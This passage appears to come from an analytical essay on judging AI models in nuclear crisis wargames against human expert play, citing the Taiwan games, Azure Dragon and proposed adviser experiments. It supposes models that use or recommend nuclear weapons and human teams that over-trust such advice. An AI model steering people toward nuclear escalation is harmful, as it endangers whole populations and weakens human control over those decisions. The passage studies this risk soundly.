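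Two groups can also have the same average for different reasons. In the International Crisis Wargame, only teams with the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. A model that used nuclear weapons 9 per cent of the time, whether or not it had the cyber weapon, would match the experts' average but would be far more dangerous than they were in a crisis where the enemy could retaliate.

The right standard depends on what the model is for. A model that stands in for a human player should reproduce human behaviour, including mistakes. In the Taiwan games, for example, one American team used nuclear weapons because it wrongly believed it was losing. A model that advises a real government should not make that mistake, even if many experts have.

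League and Dawson argue that people should judge the usefulness of AI in wargames against human play, not perfection. That standard is reasonable for a research tool, since human players have biases too, but it is too lenient for an adviser in a nuclear crisis. Expert players used nuclear weapons in eight of the 15 Taiwan games, so a model that used them in six would be an improvement but still alarming.

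A rule that a model must never recommend nuclear use would avoid this problem, but it would conflict with the policy of some governments, which rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Experts also disagree about whether nuclear use can be justified. Everyone in Azure Dragon accepted that imminent defeat could justify first use, while many players in the Taiwan games opposed any nuclear use, and measuring human behaviour cannot settle which group was right.

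When a model serves only as an adviser, how people respond to its advice may matter more than how often the model itself chooses to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rautenbach proposes an experiment that would measure people's responses by giving an AI adviser to only some human teams. A model that recommended a strike in 5 per cent of crises would do far more harm if players trusted it over their own judgement than if they always rejected the recommendation.
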